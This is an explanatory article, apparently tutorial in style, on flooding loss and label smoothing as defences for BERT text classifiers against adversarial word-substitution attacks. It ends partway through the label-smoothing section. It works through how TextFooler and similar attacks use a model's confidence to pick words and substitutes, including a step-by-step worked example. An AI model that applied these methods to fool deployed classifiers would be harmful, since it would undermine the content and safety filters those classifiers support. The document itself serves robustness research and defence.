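# Flooding loss and label smoothing as defences against adversarial text attacks

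## Text attacks, model confidence and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as positive or negative for a review, or toxic or harmless for a comment. An adversarial text attack changes the wording of an input slightly, so that a person would still give it the same label but the classifier gives it a different one. In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2018) reported a 100% success rate when they attacked the commercial sentiment services of Amazon and Microsoft with altered film reviews.

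Researchers have proposed two changes to classifier training, flooding and label smoothing, as defences against text attacks. Flooding keeps the training loss from settling below a chosen positive value, while label smoothing trains on targets that give the wrong classes a small probability. Both make the classifier's predictions less confident, which matters because most text attacks use the classifier's probabilities to choose which words to change.

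### From logits to confidence

Most experiments on these defences use BERT, a language model trained on a very large body of text to fill in missing words. Developers fine-tune it into a classifier by adding an output layer and continuing to train it on labelled examples of the task, such as reviews marked positive or negative.

For each input the fine-tuned classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to 1:

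$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the true class $y$. The loss is large when $p_y$ is low and approaches zero as $p_y$ approaches 1.

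It never gets there. With two classes, the probability depends only on the gap between the true class's logit and the other one:

| Gap between logits | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Any gap above zero gives the right answer, so the last three rows have the same accuracy, but the loss keeps falling. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true class's logit is $p_y - 1$, which is negative for every finite set of logits. Gradient descent therefore keeps raising that logit, by smaller and smaller amounts, long after the model classifies every training example correctly.

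Large networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their confidence is higher than the share of their predictions that are correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that once a network has enough capacity to fit all its training labels, it can lower the loss further only by raising its confidence in them. This extra fitting can still improve accuracy. In one of the paper's runs, which trained an image classifier on the CIFAR-100 dataset, the test error fell from 29% to 27% late in training, even though the predicted probabilities got worse and the test loss rose.

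### Calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and how often the model is right. Of 100 predictions that a perfectly calibrated model makes with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Formally, for a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ with confidence $\hat{P}$,

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

No finite test set can check this at every value of $p$, so researchers group predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and compare averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the differences:

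$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin. Suppose one bin holds 60 of 100 predictions, with an average confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other bin holds the remaining 40, with an average confidence of 0.70, and 28 are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

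Because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, it penalises underconfidence and overconfidence equally. It also does not measure accuracy itself. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6 has an ECE of zero. ECE is still commonly used. *VOLTA* (2026) reviews work that uses it, including a 2021 comparison in which some newer image architectures were both accurate and well calibrated. The overconfidence that Guo and colleagues found is therefore not a fixed property of large networks.

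Calibration in this sense is measured on ordinary test data, so we cannot infer from a low ECE on unmodified reviews how the model will handle a review edited to fool it.

### A word-substitution attack, step by step

Text attacks differ in what the attacker can see and what the attacker changes. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and read the model's outputs, while a white-box attacker also has the parameters and gradients. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) sort attacks by what they change into character-level, word-level, sentence-level and mixed attacks. They note that a spell-checker can easily detect character-level attacks. Word-substitution attacks matter most for flooding and label smoothing.

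The standard example is TextFooler, a black-box attack that Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced. Take the review "a slow start but a wonderful finish", which a classifier labels positive with probability 0.97. (The review and all the probabilities in this example are invented.) The attacker first deletes each word in turn, submits what is left, and notes how far the probability of "positive" drops:

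| Word removed | Probability of "positive" | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| finish | 0.88 | 0.09 |
| but | 0.91 | 0.06 |
| start | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| a (either one) | 0.97 | 0.00 |
| slow | 0.99 | −0.02 |

After discarding function words such as "but" and "a", the attacker starts with the top-ranked word, "wonderful", and tries substitutes. "Marvellous" gives a probability of 0.95, "terrific" 0.92 and "wondrous" 0.66. All three are above 0.5, so the label doesn't change. The attacker keeps "wondrous", which lowers the probability most, and moves on to "finish". Now "ending" gives 0.61, "finale" 0.57 and "conclusion" 0.44. The search stops there because the model classifies "a slow start but a wondrous conclusion" as negative. The attack took 14 queries: one for the original, seven for deletions and six for substitutions.

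The real algorithm restricts the substitutes further. Jin and colleagues drew up to 50 candidates per word from a set of word vectors designed for finding synonyms, kept those with the same part of speech, and rejected any that changed the sentence's meaning too much, as measured by a separate similarity model. If several candidates flip the label, the attacker takes the one closest in meaning to the original. Against BERT on MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, the attack cut accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, changed 16.7% of the words, and used an average of 166 queries per review.

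The attacker uses the model's confidence at every step of this procedure to order the words, to pick the best substitute when none flips the label, and to carry progress over from one word to the next. When Jin and colleagues chose the words at random instead of ranking them, and changed the same share of words, BERT's accuracy under attack rose from 11.5% to 68.3% on MR and from 12.5% to 80.8% on AG News, a set of news stories in four topics. The random version still chose its substitutes by confidence, so these increases understate how much the search depends on it.

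A defence can therefore reduce an attack's success without making the classifier any less sensitive to wording, if it makes the probabilities a poor guide to which words matter. Researchers call this gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the attack can no longer use the probabilities to find them. When a training method that alters a model's confidence appears to improve robustness, gradient masking is a possible explanation.

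Four other attacks recur in the literature, and each varies the same scheme:

- BERT-Attack, from Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, masks words instead of deleting them, ranks them by the drop in the true class's logit, and takes its substitutes from a BERT model's predictions for that position in the sentence.
- TextBugger ranks sentences before words, and for each chosen word tries four small misspellings (an inserted space, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a lookalike character) as well as a similar word. It has a white-box version that ranks words by gradient.
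- BAE, from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, hides a word and lets BERT fill the gap, and can also insert new words beside the existing ones.
- SemAttack, from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *SemAttack*, is a white-box attack that uses gradients to shift the word vectors, then picks the nearest real word from a pool of typos, dictionary synonyms and neighbours in BERT's vector space.

### Adversarial training and its cost

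The established defence is adversarial training, in which the model learns from inputs altered so as to raise its loss. With images this is straightforward, because a pixel can change by a tiny amount. Words cannot, and a program that swaps words has no guarantee of preserving the label. Many researchers therefore leave the text alone and alter the vectors that represent the words inside the model. If $X$ is the matrix of word vectors for an input, $y$ its label and $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, training aims at

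$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation $\delta$ of size at most $\epsilon$, and the outer minimum is ordinary training against it.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the inner maximum. It starts with a small random $\delta$, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls $\delta$ back whenever it exceeds the size limit. After $K$ steps, the training algorithm updates the parameters once. Each step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so one update takes $K+1$ passes where ordinary fine-tuning takes one. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) report that this takes about two hours per epoch for BERT on the 25,000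 training reviews of the IMDB dataset, using a single graphics card. Their own method takes only one step, so each update needs two passes.

The backward pass that yields the gradient for $\delta$ also yields the gradient for the parameters with almost no extra computation. PGD discards the parameter gradient at every step but the last. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) averages the parameter gradients from all $K$ steps and then makes one update, as if the batch were $K$ times larger. *TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) limits the size of the perturbation word by word instead of over the whole sentence.

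TAVAT and FreeLB, two forms of adversarial training, are only modestly faster than a third, PGD. *Flooding-X* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022), the paper that proposed flooding as a defence for BERT, timed one pass through SST-2, a set of about 67,000 short film-review texts. Ordinary fine-tuning took 260 seconds, while TAVAT took 967, FreeLB 1,041 and PGD 1,305, or about 3.7 to 5 times as long. This extra time is the main practical argument for looking at faster methods.

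It is less clear how much the extra computation protects a model against real word swaps. Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary who can move word vectors freely is strictly stronger than one limited to actual words. That is true within the limit on how far the vectors can move, but a synonym's vector may lie well outside it. They also designed FreeLB to improve accuracy on ordinary text and set its security benefits aside, so a new defence that beats FreeLB under attack is beating a method built mainly for another purpose. The comparison is still standard, and *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) lists PGD, FreeLB, TAVAT and Flooding-X among its baselines.

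### Measuring robustness

Papers on text attacks usually report three percentages. Clean accuracy is accuracy on the unmodified test texts. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the model classifies correctly after the attack, with texts it misclassified from the start counted as wrong. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct predictions that the attack changes. Many papers also report the average number of queries per text, because a model that takes more queries to fool is considered harder to attack.

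The three percentages are tied together. If a model classifies a share $C$ of the texts correctly and the attack flips a share $S$ of those, the share that survives is

$$A = C \times (1 - S), \qquad \text{so} \qquad S = 1 - \frac{A}{C}.$$

Liu and colleagues reported that ordinary fine-tuned BERT had 92.7% clean accuracy on SST-2 and 10.8% accuracy under TextFooler. The formula gives a success rate of 88.3%, and they printed 88.4%, a difference due to rounding. They define the rate as a share of "all the involved texts". Dividing by the whole test set would give 81.9%, so their figure evidently counts only the texts that BERT classified correctly before the attack.

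Not every row of their results passes this check. For undefended BERT on IMDB under BERT-Attack, they report 95.0% clean accuracy, 20.3% accuracy under attack and a 76.1% success rate, but the formula gives 78.6%. They measured clean accuracy on the full test set and ran the attacks on 800 sampled reviews, but chance variation in the sample is very unlikely to explain the gap, because clean accuracy on those reviews would have to be about 85%. Accuracy under attack is safer to compare across papers than success rate.

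Papers also define success rate differently. Wang and colleagues count every attacked text that ends up with a wrong label as a success, including those the model misclassified before the attack. They report that SemAttack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on five-class Yelp reviews from 70.6% to 2.4%. The success rate is 97.6% by their definition and 96.6% by the definition above. The difference grows as clean accuracy falls or as the attack gets weaker.

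The two measures can rank models differently. If an attack reduces a model's accuracy from 95% to 21%, its success rate is 78%. If it reduces another model's accuracy from 80% to 20%, its success rate is 75%. The second model looks more robust by success rate, although it gets fewer texts right both before and after the attack.

Some successful attacks do not expose a mistake by the model. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked people to judge the sentiment of original and attacked texts from three datasets. Their judgments matched the original label for 90 to 96% of the originals, but for only 79 to 83% of the texts altered by TextFooler and 84 to 85% of those altered by BAE's word-replacement mode. In some of the attacked texts, the changes had altered or blurred the meaning, so a classifier that changed its answer was not clearly wrong.

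A larger error in the opposite direction makes models look more robust than they are. Each attack searches a limited set of substitutes, and when it fails, a better search might still have found a wording that fools the model. Accuracy under a particular attack is therefore an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker allowed the same kinds of change. The true figure could be much lower for a defence that alters the probabilities guiding the search.

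## The flooding loss: definition and mathematical argument

Flooding was designed to improve accuracy on ordinary test data, not to defend against attacks. In *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2020) accepted perfect training accuracy but blamed the near-zero training loss that follows it for overconfidence and worse test results. Older remedies such as weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, make it harder for the loss to reach zero but don't let the developer choose where it settles. With flooding, the developer picks a positive flood level $b$, and training keeps the loss near it.

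### How flooding reverses the update

If $J(\theta)$ is the ordinary training loss for parameters $\theta$, flooding trains on

$$\tilde{J}(\theta) = |J(\theta) - b| + b.$$

Above $b$ the two losses are equal. Below $b$ the formula becomes $2b - J$, so $\tilde{J}$ rises as $J$ falls. The gradient is therefore the ordinary one with a sign in front:

$$\nabla \tilde{J}(\theta) = \text{sign}\bigl(J(\theta) - b\bigr)\,\nabla J(\theta).$$

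An optimiser that minimises $\tilde{J}$ takes a normal gradient descent step when the loss is above $b$ and a gradient ascent step, which raises the loss, when it is below $b$. The "$+\,b$" does not affect the gradient. It only keeps the reported loss equal to the ordinary loss above the flood level. Implementing the method takes one extra line of code.

Training normally works through the data in small batches, so the comparison with $b$ happens batch by batch. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and two successive batches have average losses of 0.3 and 0.06:

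| Batch loss | Flooded loss | Gradient multiplied by | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 | +1 | descent |
| 0.06 | 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.14 | −1 | ascent |

The model learns from the first batch and partly unlearns the second. If the optimiser had processed both batches together, their average loss would have been 0.18, which is above $b$, so it would have performed gradient descent on both. The flooded loss would also have been 0.18, while the average of the two flooded batch losses is 0.22. Ishida and colleagues prove that the average of the flooded batch losses is never smaller than the flooded loss on the full data, so training on batches minimises an upper bound on the intended objective.

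The two objectives differ whenever some batches are above $b$ and others below it. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *iFlood*, point out that this difference grows as batches get smaller. This matters for BERT because long texts force small batches. In their timing runs, Liu and colleagues used 32 texts per batch on SST-2 but only 4 on IMDB. In a batch of 4, one difficult review can determine whether the training step aims to lower or raise the loss on the other three.

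Once the loss reaches $b$, it moves up and down around $b$ until training ends. Early stopping could halt training at the same loss, but flooding keeps changing the parameters. Ishida and colleagues expected the parameters to "random walk" among settings with the same loss and drift into a flat region, where small changes to the parameters barely change the loss. Many researchers associate flat regions with better accuracy on new data. In Ishida and colleagues' plots for image classifiers, the test loss was lower and flatter around the final parameters than around the parameters at the point when a batch loss first dropped below $b$.

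They also proved a theorem about using the training loss to estimate the true loss, which is the loss the model would have on unlimited new data. For an overfitted model, the training loss is too low. Suppose the true loss is 0.25 and the training loss is 0.06. With $b = 0.1$, the flooded loss is 0.14, which is closer. The theorem is that, for any fixed model and any $b$ no larger than the true loss, the flooded loss estimates the true loss with a mean squared error no greater than that of the training loss. It applies only to a model chosen in advance, so it does not prove that training with flooding produces a better model. It also does not cover altered inputs.

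### What flooding does to confidence

For a single example, a loss of 0.1 corresponds to a probability of $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ for the true class. It is tempting to conclude that a model trained with $b = 0.1$ is about 90% confident in everything it has learned. But flooding fixes only the average loss, and very different sets of predictions have the same average:

| Losses of four examples | Average | Probabilities of the true class |
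|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.905 for all four |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.990, 0.990, 0.990, 0.691 |

In the second row, three of the four examples stay at 99%. With ten examples, nine losses of 0.01 and one of 0.91 also average 0.1. The tenth example's true class then has a probability of 0.40, so with two classes the model gets it wrong. An average loss of $b$ fixes the geometric mean of the true-class probabilities at $e^{-b}$, but not the individual probabilities.

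The gradients suggest that uneven outcomes like the second row are the normal case. The derivative of the loss with respect to the true-class logit, $p_y - 1$, is about −0.01 for each easy example in that row and −0.31 for the hard one. Below the flood level, all four derivatives change sign but keep their size. The ascent step therefore pushes the hard example's logit down about 31 times as strongly as an easy one's, and the next descent step pushes it back up, while the easy examples hardly move. Real updates are less regular because all examples share the same parameters, but Xie and colleagues saw the same unevenness when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the ten-class CIFAR-10 dataset with $b = 0.03$. A considerable share of the individual losses ended up far from 0.03.

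A text attack works on one text at a time, and the average loss is a poor guide to the model's confidence on any particular text. Flooding lowers confidence on some training examples, but the model may still classify a given review with a probability of 99% or more, much as it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Flood levels for individual examples

Xie and colleagues' remedy, iFlood, applies the flood level to each example separately. For $N$ examples with losses $L_1, \dots, L_N$, it trains on

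$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(|L_i - b| + b\bigr).$$

Flooding averages the losses and then compares the result with $b$, whereas iFlood compares each loss with $b$ before averaging. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) calls this the key difference. With $b = 0.1$ and losses of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.37, iFlood raises the first three and lowers the fourth, so all four move towards 0.1. The target now corresponds to a probability of 0.905 for every training label, which with two classes means a logit gap of about 2.25.

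Their main complaint was that flooding is unstable. Repeated runs can end in different models because many sets of individual losses have the same average. To measure this, they trained ten models per method and compared their predictions in pairs using the total variation distance. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' class probabilities, averaged here over the training examples.

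| Average distance between runs | Ordinary training | Flooding | iFlood |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on SST-2 | 0.0084 | 0.0193 | 0.0099 |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 0.0003 | 0.0221 | 0.0053 |

On SST-2, flooding more than doubled the disagreement between runs, and iFlood removed most of the increase. A single run is therefore weaker evidence about flooding than about ordinary training, so comparisons under attack need several runs.

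Xie and colleagues also relate $b$ to the share $q$ of training labels that are wrong. Setting $b = -\log(1-q)$ makes iFlood's target probability $1 - q$. On this interpretation, $b = 0.1$ suits data in which about 9.5% of the labels are wrong.

Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, also work example by example, but replace the hard switch between +1 and −1 with a gradual one. Their method, SoftAD, multiplies each example's gradient by

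$$\phi(L_i - b) = \frac{L_i - b}{\sqrt{(L_i - b)^2 + 1}}.$$

With $b = 0.1$, SoftAD gives an example with loss 0.01 a weight of −0.09, one with loss 0.37 a weight of 0.26, and one with loss 3 a weight of 0.95. Examples close to the flood level barely influence the update, and no example can have a weight above 1. SoftAD is based on the hypothesis that a condition on the mean loss alone is too weak, and that the individual losses should cluster around the flood level. In the paper's tests, SoftAD had the smallest gap between test loss and training loss on all seven datasets (on CIFAR-10, 1.17 against 1.24 for flooding and 3.27 for ordinary training), with accuracy close to that of the other methods.

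AdaFlood, from Bae, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *AdaFlood*, gives each example its own flood level. Their objection is that a constant level treats all examples as equally difficult, although some are ambiguous or carry the wrong label. They estimate difficulty with auxiliary models. The training set is split into parts, and for each part an auxiliary model learns from the rest and then predicts the labels it has not seen. If that model gives the true class a probability $r_i$, the flood level is

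$$b_i = -\log\bigl((1-\gamma)\,r_i + \gamma\bigr),$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far to trust the label over the auxiliary model. Some invented values show why the correction is necessary:

| Example | $r_i$ | Flood level, γ = 0 | Flood level, γ = 0.5 | Target probability, γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Ambiguous | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.80 |
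| Probably mislabelled | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.64 | 0.53 |

Without the correction, the main model would learn to give the third label a probability of only 5%, which is harmful if the auxiliary model is wrong rather than the label. The method also requires training auxiliary models, often five. For larger networks, Bae and colleagues train one auxiliary model on all the training data, then reset and retrain its last layers for each part of the data. On CIFAR-10, this produced a main model as good as the one obtained with ten separate auxiliary models, which took three to four times as long to train.

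iFlood is the closest fit for lowering confidence on every text an attacker might choose. AdaFlood allows high confidence on easy texts because it lets their loss fall almost to zero. However, all three variants were attempts to improve ordinary accuracy, stability or tolerance of bad labels.

### From alternating steps to a flatter loss

Liu and colleagues offered a mathematical reason why flooding should also help against attacks. They considered what happens near the flood level, where descent and ascent alternate. Let $g(\theta) = \nabla J(\theta)$ be the gradient and $\varepsilon$ the learning rate. One descent step followed by one ascent step gives

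$$\theta_n = \theta_{n-1} - \varepsilon\, g(\theta_{n-1}), \qquad \theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \varepsilon\, g(\theta_n).$$

If the gradient were the same at both points, the steps would cancel. It differs slightly because the parameters have moved. Let $H$ be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. To first order,

$$g(\theta_n) \approx g(\theta_{n-1}) - \varepsilon H g(\theta_{n-1}).$$

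Substituting this into the second step cancels the two terms in $\varepsilon$ and leaves

$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \varepsilon^2 H g(\theta_{n-1}) = \theta_{n-1} - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\nabla \|g(\theta_{n-1})\|^2,$$

because the gradient of $\|g\|^2$ is $2Hg$. The pair of steps amounts to one descent step, with learning rate $\varepsilon^2/2$, on the squared length of the gradient. In other words, the model stops reducing its loss and starts looking for places where the loss has a gentler slope.

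For example, suppose a model has two parameters and its loss is $50x^2 + 0.5y^2$, which is steep in $x$ and shallow in $y$. The loss is about 0.1 at $x = 0.045$, $y = 0$, where the gradient has length 4.5, and also at $x = 0$, $y = 0.45$, where the gradient has length 0.45. With a step size of $\varepsilon = 0.005$, a descent step multiplies $x$ by 0.5 and an ascent step multiplies it by 1.5, so a descent step followed by an ascent step shrinks $x$ by a quarter. The same two steps shrink $y$ by 0.0025%. Repeating them therefore brings $x$, the steep direction, close to zero while $y$ barely changes.

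Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*, put this idea on firmer ground. They studied gradient regularisation, which adds a penalty on $\|g\|^2$ to the loss, and showed that flooding applies a version of it without an explicit penalty. Their theorem covers training on the full dataset, at a moment when one step carries the loss across $b$. If the loss starts below $b$, the ascent step and the descent step that follows it satisfy

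$$\theta_{t+2} = \theta_t - \varepsilon^2\,\frac{g\bigl(\theta_t + \varepsilon g(\theta_t)\bigr) - g(\theta_t)}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is exact. The fraction is a forward finite difference, which estimates $Hg$ from two nearby gradients. When the loss starts above $b$, as in Liu and colleagues' derivation, the fraction is instead a backward difference, taken in the opposite direction. The direction matters somewhat in explicit gradient regularisation, where Karakida and colleagues found that the forward version gave better test accuracy. It may not matter for flooding, because a long run of alternating steps can be divided into pairs either way.

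They then checked the prediction on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 with $b = 0.05$. The loss came close to the flood level around the tenth epoch, and the gradient norm began to fall once flooding dominated the updates. Runs with a larger initial learning rate ended with a smaller gradient norm, as the theorem implies. This is good evidence that the mechanism exists in a real network, but the experiment used images, and alongside the gradient it measured ordinary test accuracy rather than accuracy under attack.

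In the same experiments, ordinary training without flooding always ended with a gradient norm of almost zero, whatever the learning rate, because the gradient vanishes along with the loss. This is a difficulty for the robustness argument, because if a small gradient were enough to make a model robust, ordinary fine-tuning would already do it. The derivation can at most show that flooding favours small gradients among parameter settings whose loss is near $b$. It does not compare those settings with the ones that ordinary training reaches.

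### How well the argument fits BERT under attack

Liu and colleagues' derivation requires descent and ascent steps to alternate strictly. Holland and Nakatani state this condition explicitly, requiring the loss to cross the threshold in a single step. Two descent steps in a row do not cancel, so the ordinary movement of size $\varepsilon$ is much larger than the effect of size $\varepsilon^2$.

It also needs the same data in both steps. Liu and colleagues describe a descent step on one batch and an ascent step on the next, but write a single gradient function for both. If the batches are $A$ and $B$, with gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ and Hessian $H_B$ for the second, the calculation gives

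$$\theta_{n+1} \approx \theta_{n-1} - \varepsilon\,(g_A - g_B) - \varepsilon^2 H_B\, g_A.$$

The $\varepsilon$ term no longer vanishes, and with small batches it will usually be much larger than the $\varepsilon^2$ term. It does not average out like random noise, because flooding descends on batches with losses above $b$ and ascends on batches with losses below $b$. It tends to pull the losses of hard and easy batches together, much as iFlood does for single examples. This may be useful, but it is a different mechanism from the search for flat regions.

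The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while BERT fine-tuning normally uses Adam, as Xie and colleagues did. Adam moves along a running average of recent gradients and rescales each parameter's step by the typical size of its past gradients. When flooding flips the gradient's sign, the running average still contains the earlier gradients, so the parameters may keep moving in the old direction for a step or more. Fine-tuning learning rates are also tiny. Xie and colleagues tried two for BERT, and at one of them, 2 × 10⁻⁵, the derivation's step size of $\varepsilon^2/2$ is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Adam's rescaling means this is not the true step size, but Karakida and colleagues found that the effect weakened as the learning rate fell. They were training an image network from scratch, where rates are typically far higher.

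These points all concern whether flooding reaches a flat region. The argument has a more serious gap between flatness and robustness, because the derivation covers small changes to the parameters, while an attacker changes the input.

*Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a direct counterexample. It compares two networks that both reach about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under the same attack, one keeps 44.71% accuracy and the other falls to 0.0%. Plots of their loss around the trained parameters show no obvious difference, but plots around the inputs show the fragile network's images in narrow valleys and the robust network's in wide, flat areas.

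Liu and colleagues cite, among other work for the link, *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021), which found that flatter parameter regions went with better robustness. However, that study used adversarially trained image models and measured the flatness of the loss on adversarial examples. Flooding trains only on clean text, and the two-step argument concerns the loss on clean text. A model's loss can be flat on ordinary reviews but steep on attacked ones.

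There is a partial bridge between the two kinds of flatness. Suppose a layer multiplies a vector of features $\varphi$ by a weight matrix $W$, and the features change by $A\varphi$ for some small matrix $A$. Then

$$W(\varphi + A\varphi) = (W + WA)\,\varphi,$$

so the change to the features has the same effect as a change to the weights. If the loss is flat in those weights, it tolerates such changes in the features. *Relative Flatness and Generalization* (2020) builds on this connection, under two conditions. Nearby points must share the same label, which is reasonable for true synonyms. The measure of flatness must also take account of the size of the weights, because in many networks one can scale one layer up and the next one down without altering any prediction, and this changes ordinary flatness. The quantity $\|g\|^2$ has no such correction. It is also the gradient of an average over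 many examples, whose individual gradients can be large and cancel out. And a word swap may move the features much further than "small" allows.

Cai, Peng and Du (2021) had already made an informal version of the robustness argument in their paper on *Jitter*, a variant of flooding that draws $b$ at random at every step. They argued that an attack must raise the loss by some minimum amount to change the prediction, and that this takes a larger change to the input when the loss curve is flatter. The argument is sound if the curve is the loss as a function of the input, but flooding is supposed to flatten the loss as a function of the parameters.

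Liu and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about inputs. They added random noise to the word vectors of SST-2 texts and plotted the change in loss. The loss was smoother for Flooding-X, their version of flooding, than for any other model, including the adversarially trained ones. This evidence is more relevant to attacks than the derivation is, but it has two weaknesses. Random noise rarely comes close to the worst-case change that an attacker searches for, and smaller logits alone can make the loss smoother.

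To see this, take a two-class model and divide all its logits by 4. Every prediction stays the same, so the same edits fool both versions. Now consider an edit that moves the original model's logit gap from 8 to −4, which flips the label:

| | Loss before edit | Loss after edit | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 0.0003 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Logits divided by 4 | 0.127 | 1.31 | 1.19 |

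The second model's loss rises less than a third as much, although the model is exactly as easy to fool. Flooding keeps the training loss from approaching zero, so it probably also makes the logits smaller. A smoother loss curve can therefore occur with or without a real gain in robustness, and the only way to tell is to measure which predictions change.

### Gradient accordance: how Flooding-X chooses b

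The derivation does not give a value for $b$. Ishida and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the best accuracy on held-out data. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy under attack was very sensitive to $b$ and wanted to avoid a long search. They assumed that the best value is the training loss at the point where the model is about to overfit, and proposed detecting that point with a signal called gradient accordance. Flooding-X is flooding with $b$ chosen this way.

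The idea is to check whether learning from some examples helps or hurts on others. If the model takes a small step on example 1, with gradient $g_1$, the loss on example 2 changes by about $-\varepsilon\, g_1 \cdot g_2$. When the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product is positive and both losses fall. When they conflict, progress on one example undoes progress on the other. Comparing every pair of examples would take too long, so the method compares groups:

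1. Divide each training batch by class. For a sentiment task, this gives a positive and a negative sub-batch.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for each sub-batch with respect to the model's parameters.
3. For two batches $s$ and $t$, take the cosine similarity between the gradient of each class in $s$ and the gradient of every other class in $t$. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.
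4. Average these values to get the accordance of the two batches. With $k$ classes,

$$S(s,t) = \frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i \ne j}\cos\bigl(g_s^{\,i},\, g_t^{\,j}\bigr).$$

5. Combine the scores of all pairs of batches in a stretch of training, which may be an epoch or part of one.
6. Repeat this as training proceeds, find the stretch in which the score changes sign, and take $b$ from the range of training losses there.

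For example, if the positive sub-batch of $s$ and the negative sub-batch of $t$ have a cosine of 0.30, and the opposite pairing has −0.10, the accordance of the two batches is 0.10. (The printed formula for step 5 divides by twice the number of pairs it adds up, which halves the score but leaves its sign alone.)

It is unclear which sign marks overfitting, because Liu and colleagues contradict themselves. They define a negative score as meaning that the model has overfitted to some batches, because an update based on the epoch raises the loss of its batches on average. In the caption of the figure that plots the score, they describe a model above the zero line as overfitted, but they also mark the ranges in which the score goes from positive to negative. When they discuss the figure later, they describe the score turning from negative to positive just before the test loss starts to rise.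 Someone who reimplements the method can still look for a change of sign, but should check it against the loss on held-out data before setting $b$.

The derivation fits the definition in which a negative score means conflict, but conflict between classes need not mean overfitting. In a two-class model, the output layer adds a constant, called a bias, to each logit. Examples of each class always push the bias towards their own class, so this part of the gradient contributes a negative amount to the score throughout training. The total is above zero only if the two classes' gradients agree strongly enough on the other parameters.

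The rule is also not directly connected to the flat-region argument. It is based on when overfitting begins on ordinary text, so using it against attacks assumes that the same loss level is best for both ordinary and attacked text. The result can also be unclear. On QNLI, a set of about 105,000 question-and-sentence pairs, the score changed so mildly during training that Liu and colleagues found the onset of overfitting hard to locate. They believed a better flood level existed for that dataset but didn't search for it, because the method was meant to avoid such searches.

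## Label smoothing: definition and mathematical argument

Label smoothing changes the training labels, whereas flooding changes how training uses the loss. An ordinary label gives the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0, while a smoothed label moves a small share of the probability to the other classes. Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues proposed the method for image classifiers in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015). They argued that ordinary labels encourage overfitting and drive the logits far apart, which makes a model slower to adapt. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, smoothing lowered the error rate by about 0.2 percentage points.

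### The smoothed target and the logit gap

With $K$ classes and a smoothing factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the target for class $k$ is

$$q_k = (1-\alpha)\,y_k + \frac{\alpha}{K},$$

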